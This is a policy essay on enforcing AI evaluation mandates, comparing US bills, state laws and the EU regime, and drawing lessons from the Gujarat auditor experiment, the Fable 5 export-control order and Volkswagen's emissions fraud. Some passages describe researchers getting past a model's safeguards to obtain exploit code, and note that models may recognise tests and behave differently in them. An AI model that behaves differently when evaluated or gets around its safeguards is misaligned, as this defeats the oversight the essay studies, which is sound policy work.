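1. A body that wants a licence proposes its own tests and methods to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The official must find that the methods are adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires an IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must disclose any important limit on its access.
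3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
6. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

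The process also covers models that the developer uses only internally. Sending reports to the developer and officials at the same time makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a bad finding away before officials see it. Tests could improve without a new law, because each IVO proposes its own methods and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete.

But the bill does not require an IVO to approve each release or to test every model itself. A developer could release a model between two reports. If the IVO recommends a correction, the developer has to respond but could reply that it plans to do nothing. The bill leaves it to the Under Secretary to write rules on when a correction becomes compulsory.

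The IVO also applies an unusual standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 6% chance, the expected harm is $60 billion and the model fails. Current evaluations cannot reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 6% chance.

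This standard also allows more risk from more useful models. If the same model were expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, it would pass with almost a 20% chance of disaster. A developer could therefore meet the standard by making its model more useful, which it already wants to do, so the rule would add less safety research than a fixed limit on risk. One defence is that society accepts more risk from more valuable technologies. But much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers, while other people would bear much of the risk.

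The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the first licence followed three months after the rules, these developers would have until about the end of November 2028 to hire one. The first regular report might not arrive until May 2029.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

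Under the July bill, the developer chooses and pays its verifier. A large experiment in India tested how much this kind of arrangement matters.

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try another system. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to keep the old arrangement. For the others, they changed three main things for two years:

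- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the factory.
- Other engineers revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not choosing and paying them. This makes it unlikely that the old system's false reports were due to worse auditors.

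Factories under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties. The experiment therefore shows that more honest checks can change what a company does, even though the pollution limits stayed the same.

The effect on AI research could be similarly large. In the earlier example, failing cost a developer $300m, and making a dangerous model safe was worth $210m if the test caught 80% of such models. The old Gujarat auditors caught at most 12% of violators (7 out of 59). If a verifier caught only 12% of dangerous models, making one safe would raise its chance of passing by at most 12 percentage points. That would be worth no more than $36m, so a $50m research programme would no longer pay for itself.

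The comparison is imperfect because anyone with the right instruments can measure smoke again the next day, whereas two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model can help build a weapon. Some apparent leniency in an AI verifier would therefore be real uncertainty. But uncertainty also gives a verifier more room to please its customer, so the case for removing the customer's influence is probably stronger for AI than for smoke. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it does not show how well random assignment would work without repeat checks.

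### Can competition keep verifiers honest?

Supporters of IVOs say verifiers will stay honest because they must compete and can lose their licences. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in a statement on Capitol Releases. He argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, but that "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" can.

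Competition among verifiers helps only if the people choosing the verifier want accuracy. In Gujarat, auditors competed for the business of factories that wanted favourable reports. An AI developer might prefer a strict verifier if its customers, insurers or investors trusted strict verifiers more. Otherwise it has reason to choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

The licence is a more serious safeguard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified prove unacceptably risky. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to act. This gives the IVO a good reason to report problems. But a lenient report can win a contract this year, while a catastrophe that exposes it may come many years later or not at all. An IVO might reasonably accept a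 small chance of losing its licence in exchange for steady work.

Regulators may also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence if there are few other IVOs. If three IVOs serve five developers and one loses its licence, the other two suddenly have to take on its clients. The bill partly accounts for this by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

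Freedman's phrase "accountable for real-world outcomes" fits the July text poorly in one respect, because the bill protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small verifier might face claims thousands of times larger than its fees, and perhaps nobody would enter the business. But with such broad immunity, licensing is almost the only thing that keeps verifiers careful.

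Congress could add most of the Gujarat reforms and still use private verifiers. The bill already makes large developers pay an annual registration fee to the Under Secretary. A similar fee could pay the IVOs, and the Under Secretary could assign them to developers. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, and choosing some findings at random for this could provide checks like those in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder in such a small market, because a new verifier might take months to learn how a developer works. Keeping each verifier with a developer for a few years before rotating would reduce the time lost to this.

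### Can the government do the testing itself?

The government may not need a private market for assessments if only a few companies need testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, makes this point about a framework that would build up private assessors from nothing. It suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent.

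An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, took this approach. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over information on request, and could not deploy a model unless they did. But the bill set no pass mark, so it would not automatically block a developer whose model did badly.

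The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model's answer about such a weapon is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which details are secret and which are correct. Private evaluators usually don't know this, and the government cannot publish a guide. Officials can give some private staff security clearances, but a government body with cleared experts starts with a large advantage in these areas. Its advantage is smaller in testing for deception or loss of control, where much of the expertise is at AI companies, universities and private evaluators.

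Money and staff are the obvious weakness. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has a $15m appropriation. The Great American AI Act, a longer draft by Obernolte and Trahan from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would authorise $100m a year, according to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

A rough calculation suggests that $15m is too little and $100m may be enough. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each model takes an evaluation team 20 working days to test. That comes to 600 days of testing a year. One team works about 230 days a year, so the government would need three teams if releases were evenly spaced, and more if they came close together. With 15 specialists per team, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads, the staff would cost $22.5m a year, before any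 spending on computing, secure buildings or new tests. These figures are invented, but even if the true cost were four times as high, it would be small compared with the cost of developing the models.

Hiring experts may be harder than finding the money. The normal federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. The Great American AI Act would let CAISI pay critical technical experts above that scale. Private IVOs could set whatever salaries they liked, which is one of the better arguments for them. But they would recruit from the same small group of people, so the number of experts would not grow in proportion to the number of licensed IVOs.

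A government testing requirement is less effective without enough staff to carry it out. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the requirement binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If officials must finish testing before a model is released, a shortage of testers delays safe models along with dangerous ones. Otherwise, the shortage means that models are released untested.

### Evaluators inside the company

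The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under the discussion draft, they would test models before both internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the fuller discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the draft with the other bills in Congress and judge it the strongest.

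California legislators made a similar proposal in the first days of their new session in December 2026. It would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal is part of a group of bills that also deal with self-improving AI systems.

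Evaluators based inside the company avoid some of the problems that weaken outside evaluations, such as short visits and late changes to the model. They can follow a model from training to release, see which version the company plans to sell and ask the engineers about strange results. They can also monitor internal deployment much more easily than outsiders can, since it begins without a public launch.

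Working in the building can also compromise an evaluator. People who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, or hope to work there. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants stay at one site. It also matters who employs the evaluator. Boeing's authorised employees knew its aircraft well, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The SAFE AI Act avoids this conflict by using government evaluators. California's auditors would be weaker if the developer could choose or dismiss them.

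What an evaluator can vouch for depends on access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". These levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what evaluators get to see. AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. At each higher level, auditors examine the company more deeply and rely less on what it tells them. At AAL-4, the highest, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors.

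Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top levels depend partly on methods that nobody has yet developed. The highest level requires continuous verification, which yearly visits cannot provide, so a law requiring that level would need evaluators with permanent access, either on site or remotely.

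The levels would be useful in a law because, without them, a company could call its models "independently audited" whether an auditor had read documents for two weeks or inspected the models for a year. If each audit report had to state its level, a regulator could require a higher level for more dangerous models, and developers would have a reason to fund the methods needed to reach it.

### Who can stop a release?

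A competent evaluator may have no power over whether a model is released. The federal proposals differ on how much power evaluators should have at least as much as on who should do the testing.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Targeted News Service, 3 December 2026). The bill relies on independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act does. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said a law should require them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

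Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer can release a model unless the Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, an attack or crime by the model itself, or loss of control. The Secretary can restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

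These orders last 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Requiring approval before release and giving officials an emergency power to stop a release differ most when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. If approval is required, the model stays off the market until the developer produces better evidence, whereas under an emergency power the developer can sell it immediately. Requiring approval therefore gives developers a stronger incentive to do research, but it also delays safe models more. An emergency power is less burdensome and suits dangers that officials can clearly identify.

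The SAFE AI Act would set standards for every covered model and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much it puts into building them, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months, during which leading developers would release several generations of models.

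Each bill that makes clear who decides gives that power to a politician. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making an order, but the Secretary does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary. A Secretary could therefore ignore a serious warning from experts to protect a favoured company, or restrict a company that had displeased the administration.

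The bill makes the second abuse harder by requiring the Secretary to give written reasons, apply any relevant methods the department has already published, and send each order to Congress. It has fewer rules to deal with a Secretary who does nothing. An IVO must report an imminent risk, but the Secretary only has to consider issuing an order. The bill could address this by requiring the Secretary to explain publicly, with sensitive details removed, any decision not to act on such a report.

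An elected government should arguably make the final decision on release, because that decision depends on how much risk the public should bear. A private verifier with the power to block a release would be making that choice for everyone while being accountable to few of them. It is probably better for evaluators to publish their findings without needing political approval, and for officials to decide how to act on them.

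### Where the bills stand

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The table compares them.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who could stop a release | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | The law itself, if the developer does not take part | No pass mark | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, checked by an IVO it hires | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
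| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | IVOs | The federal government | No binding federal safety standards | Published by 4 December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The federal government, by refusing approval | Approval needed before release | Announced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Set by government | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

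Trahan's revision sets no federal standards, so it falls short of what the twenty organisations asked for. In their September letter, which is on ARI's website, they asked for the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. Hashim and colleagues also call the revision the least prescriptive of the three newest bills.

Trahan's revision drops one of the most disputed parts of the July version, which would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reports, and which targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The three newest bills all let states go further than the federal government. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not signed on to the revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with bipartisan support.

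Other drafts make different trade-offs. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. The draft, as Hashim describes it, fits poorly with Amodei's June essay, in which he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

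Little time remains to pass any of the federal bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A mandate may have a better chance in the Congress elected in November. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But a mandate will still need Republican support, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed and the president can veto them.

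California could move sooner, but a federal law might keep its plan for auditors inside companies from ever taking effect. Newsweek reports that the Great American AI Act, which nobody had formally introduced, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years if Congress passed it as drafted.

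## How can an evaluation mandate be enforced?

A developer that cares only about profit will obey a mandate if breaking it would cost more than obeying it. The expected cost of breaking it is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *C* the cost of compliance, the developer complies when

*p × F > C*

Suppose an evaluation would delay a release by a month and cost $100m in sales, and a developer that skipped it would have a 50% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200m to deter skipping. If the chance of being caught were only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion.

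Some developers would comply with an evaluation mandate even without a penalty, to protect their reputation or because their staff believe in testing. But those developers would probably have tested their models without a law, so the penalty matters most for the others.

### Are the fines large enough?

The table applies this condition to several laws and bills. The last column gives the highest compliance cost that each fine can outweigh if the chance of detection is 50%.

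| Law or bill | Fine | Cost of compliance it can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €300m, for a developer with €20bn in turnover |
| California | Up to $1m per violation | $0.5m |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Up to $1m for a first violation, then up to $3m | $0.5m, then $1.5m |
| New York, earlier version | Up to $10m, then up to $30m | $5m, then $15m |
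| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then up to 30% | $25m, then $75m, if the computing cost $500m |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1m a day | $15m for a 30-day violation, at the minimum rate |

Among the laws already enacted, only the EU's allows a single fine that could outweigh a delay that costs a developer $100m. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit becomes the higher one at €500m in turnover and reaches €200m at about €6.7bn, which the leading developers exceed. A regulator may well impose less than the maximum.

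The American fines are tiny by comparison. A developer that earns $100m a month from a model makes $1m in about seven hours. Even the smallest company under California's main duties, with annual revenue just above $500m, earns $1m in less than a day. California's cap applies to each violation, but it would take more than 200 violations there, or 68 under New York's scale, for the fines to outweigh the delay for the developer earning $100m a month.

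California's fine may still be large enough for some of the duties it enforces. The penalty clause, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), covers a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Publishing a document might cost $200,000 in staff time, and a $1m fine outweighs that if the chance of detection is above 20%. But if a framework commits the developer to hold back a dangerous model, doing so could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the fine for breaking that commitment is capped at the same $1m.

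Legislators in California and New York considered larger fines. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opposition, and the maximum fine fell from $10m to $1m. New York's earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), set fines ten times as high as the current ones and also allowed injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). The version that takes effect in January, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), provides only for fines and bars private lawsuits over violations. New York's financial regulator can also charge up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for breaches of a separate registration scheme, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

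According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would instead have tied the fine to what the developer had spent on computing, so the penalty would have grown with the size of the model. A fixed fine matters less as the industry grows.

### Taking a model off the market

An order to stop selling a model can deter a developer that would rather pay a fine than comply. In the example, each month off the market costs the developer $100m, so with a 50% chance of detection, the threat of an order lasting more than two months is enough to deter it. The order also costs the developer more if the model is more valuable, so legislators don't have to guess the right sum in advance.

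An order restricting a model can come from a regulator or a court. A regulator can usually act faster. A court hears the developer first except in emergencies, and a company that ignores an injunction risks further fines for contempt. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The draft that US Senate negotiators discussed in September combines the two routes, since Stan reports that a company could challenge a government block in federal court.

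A recall is technically easy for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. A wrongful order can therefore do a great deal of damage quickly. The United States had its first example in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

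Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and, on 12 June, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

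The directive used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. American law can also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone worldwide.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models but wants "a statutory process that is transparent,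 fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government lifted the controls after eighteen days. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that during this time it repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models, and that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code for the exploit. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

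On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

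Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales and had a strong incentive to make the jailbreak look minor. Officials may have had concerns that they could not publish. But the process is also at fault, because outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified.

The case shows that a government can stop a frontier model quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. At the hypothetical rate of $100m a month, 18 days offline would cost a developer $60m, or sixty times California's maximum fine for a violation. The order also changed what Anthropic worked on, at least for a while, but much of that work went into blocking one technique, which is close to fitting a model to a test.

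An order like this gives other developers little idea of what to research. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch and had let the government test them, but neither step protected it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the officials who received the warning had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. Sexton also asks whether they would have treated OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 the same way, given the administration's poor relations with Anthropic. A developer that suspects such decisions depend on politics may see lobbying as better protection than safety research.

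A set procedure could have helped without slowing the government much. Officials could still suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but they would then have a few days to give written reasons and run the same test on rival models already on sale. If the rivals did just as well, the order would lapse or apply to them too.

Such a procedure needs a measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The measure would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Regulators would want their own version of the measure, since these companies would be grading weaknesses in their own products.

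### Who would find out?

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% deters a developer as much as multiplying the fine by five. Most American rules do little to make detection more likely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their promises, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits will help from 2028, but even if detection were certain, a $3m fine would not deter a developer that could avoid a $100m delay by breaking the rules.

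Whistleblowers are especially useful because much of the evidence never leaves the company. An employee might know that managers dropped a test after a bad early result. California lets covered employees sue if their employer retaliates, and Wilson Sonsini notes that they can obtain injunctions and recover legal fees. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learns of a faked test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

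Incident reports can reveal after release that a developer broke a promise. California usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. But developers have to report on themselves, and if an incident would reveal a violation, a developer may prefer to risk the $1m fine for staying silent. California therefore also takes reports from the public, though outsiders will notice only some incidents.

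### Volkswagen and the road test

Regulators can also test a product again after its release, which is how Volkswagen's emissions fraud was discovered. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests. The tests followed a published driving pattern on laboratory rollers, so the software could detect them from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

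Researchers at West Virginia University, who were not looking for fraud, found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults were to blame and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators then tested updated cars and found emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

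Volkswagen faced fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the roughly 480,000 cars first identified. It still cheated for years, presumably because the people responsible thought they were very unlikely to be caught. The road test cost very little by comparison, but did more to enforce the rules than the threat of fines.

An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave well on a known test. It might do so by accident, since models often recognise tests and sometimes act differently in them. The equivalent of a road test would be to question the public version through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer. If a model gave a forbidden answer to 1% of a certain kind of request, 300 random requests of that kind would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer. The same chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests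 would require about three million requests.

A regulator could secretly question the model on sale to check whether it behaves like the one that passed. This cannot replace the original evaluation, because safeguards may hide what the model can do. The regulator could also keep a digital fingerprint of the tested model and have inspectors compare it with the files on the developer's servers.

In the Volkswagen case, American courts also sent an engineer and a manager to prison, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges. California's and New York's AI fines apply to the developer, not its managers. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's release may care little about a fine the company pays three years later, and the threat of prosecution could change that. But it could also discourage staff from writing down their doubts about a model, which would make evaluations less informative.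 A sensible limit would be to prosecute only deliberate deception, such as knowingly signing a false report, as American law already does for company accounts.

### Internal models, open weights and foreign developers

Outsiders have little evidence about a model that a developer uses only inside the company, because no customers can complain about it and there is no public version to test. California normally requires reports on internal use only every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a developer could use a dangerous model for most of a quarter before the state heard about it. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which gives officials time to ask questions before anyone uses it.

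Both rules depend on the developer's honesty. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so inspectors could check the developer's claims against records of how it used that power. Researchers have also proposed devices that would monitor AI chips directly, but these need more development. For now, the most practical ways to detect a violation are whistleblowing by staff and having evaluators inside the company.

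Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because their release is easy to see but impossible to reverse. The developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, people would have had three days to copy it before the directive arrived, and Anthropic could have done nothing about the copies. Users can also train an open-weight model further to remove its safeguards.

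A mandate for open-weight models has to work before release. Evaluators should test the model after seriously trying to remove its safeguards, since some users will do the same. A fine can still deter the developer, but only if the developer expects it before release and can afford to pay. The threat of a stop order deters much less, because the developer may earn little from each copy and copies already released keep working.

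Most of these laws formally cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes nearly every major developer in the world. The EU's rules also apply regardless of where a company is headquartered.

Collecting a fine is harder. A government has the most power over foreign developers with offices, staff or paying customers in its territory. If a developer has none, officials can pressure the local companies that distribute its model, such as app stores and cloud providers, as China does by requiring apps to show a filing number. This works fairly well for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers and poorly for weights that anyone can download from another country. Foreign open-weight models are therefore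 the hardest case for a mandate, and a strict rule at home might even push some users towards them, which would reduce the rule's benefits.

### Small updates and late evaluators

Developers update their models frequently, and most laws require a new evaluation or report only after an important change. Suppose a law requires a new test whenever an update makes a model more than 5% better at a dangerous task. A developer could release ten updates, each 4% better than the last, without triggering a test, and the final model would be 48% better than the one that passed. Regulators can close this gap by comparing each update with the last version that evaluators tested, instead of with the previous update. The second update would then require a test, because it would be more than 8% better than the tested version.

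A law also has to say what happens if the evaluator misses its deadline. If the developer can then sell the model, it may benefit from sending documents late and arguing about access until time runs out. If the developer has to keep waiting, an agency can keep the model off the market without ever justifying a refusal.

American merger law offers a partial solution. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials act. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until the companies have supplied it and a further review period has passed. An AI law could likewise start the review period only once the evaluator has the model, documents and access it needs.

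The developer could also release the model in stages. Sexton suggests giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. If the evaluator were late, the developer could sell to this group while waiting for general approval. The developer would earn some money and the evaluator would get evidence from real use, but most of the incentive to finish the evaluation would remain.

### The first months of enforcement in Europe and California

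The European AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks and impose fines. A developer that refuses a request for information can be held liable for the refusal alone. Otherwise, a developer would be better off hiding a bad test result than disclosing it.

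The EU's AI Office had already spent a year talking to developers before enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three new channels for information: a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for whistleblowers, and a route for companies that build products on someone else's model. The third could be valuable because these companies see the model's faults every day, but they also depend on its developer, so some will hesitate to complain.

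Before August, the office received information from developers and held technical discussions about how they assess and reduce risks, according to the European Commission. Discussions can fix a problem faster than a legal case, especially while the rules are new. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed its plans because of the discussions. The discussions therefore do little to deter other companies, and a single well-documented fine would probably deter them more.

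A fine of 3% of turnover deters a developer only if the EU AI Office has enough staff to build a case, and it may not have enough to investigate several developers at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

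In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and only the Attorney General can sue for fines. The November 2026 Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote identifies choices the state now has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Michael Chen, another co-author, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may consider some of the report's ideas.

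Enforcement may depend most on how detailed the frameworks are, because the Attorney General has to show that a developer broke a specific promise. Sorting incident reports well also matters, since a serious report could otherwise wait behind dozens of trivial ones.

The Carnegie report calls for stronger evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could fully automate AI research. The Attorney General could call independent evaluators as expert witnesses, which matters because the only other people who understand the tests may be the developer's own staff. If AI systems can produce a better successor in a few weeks, a summary on the current three-month timetable may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

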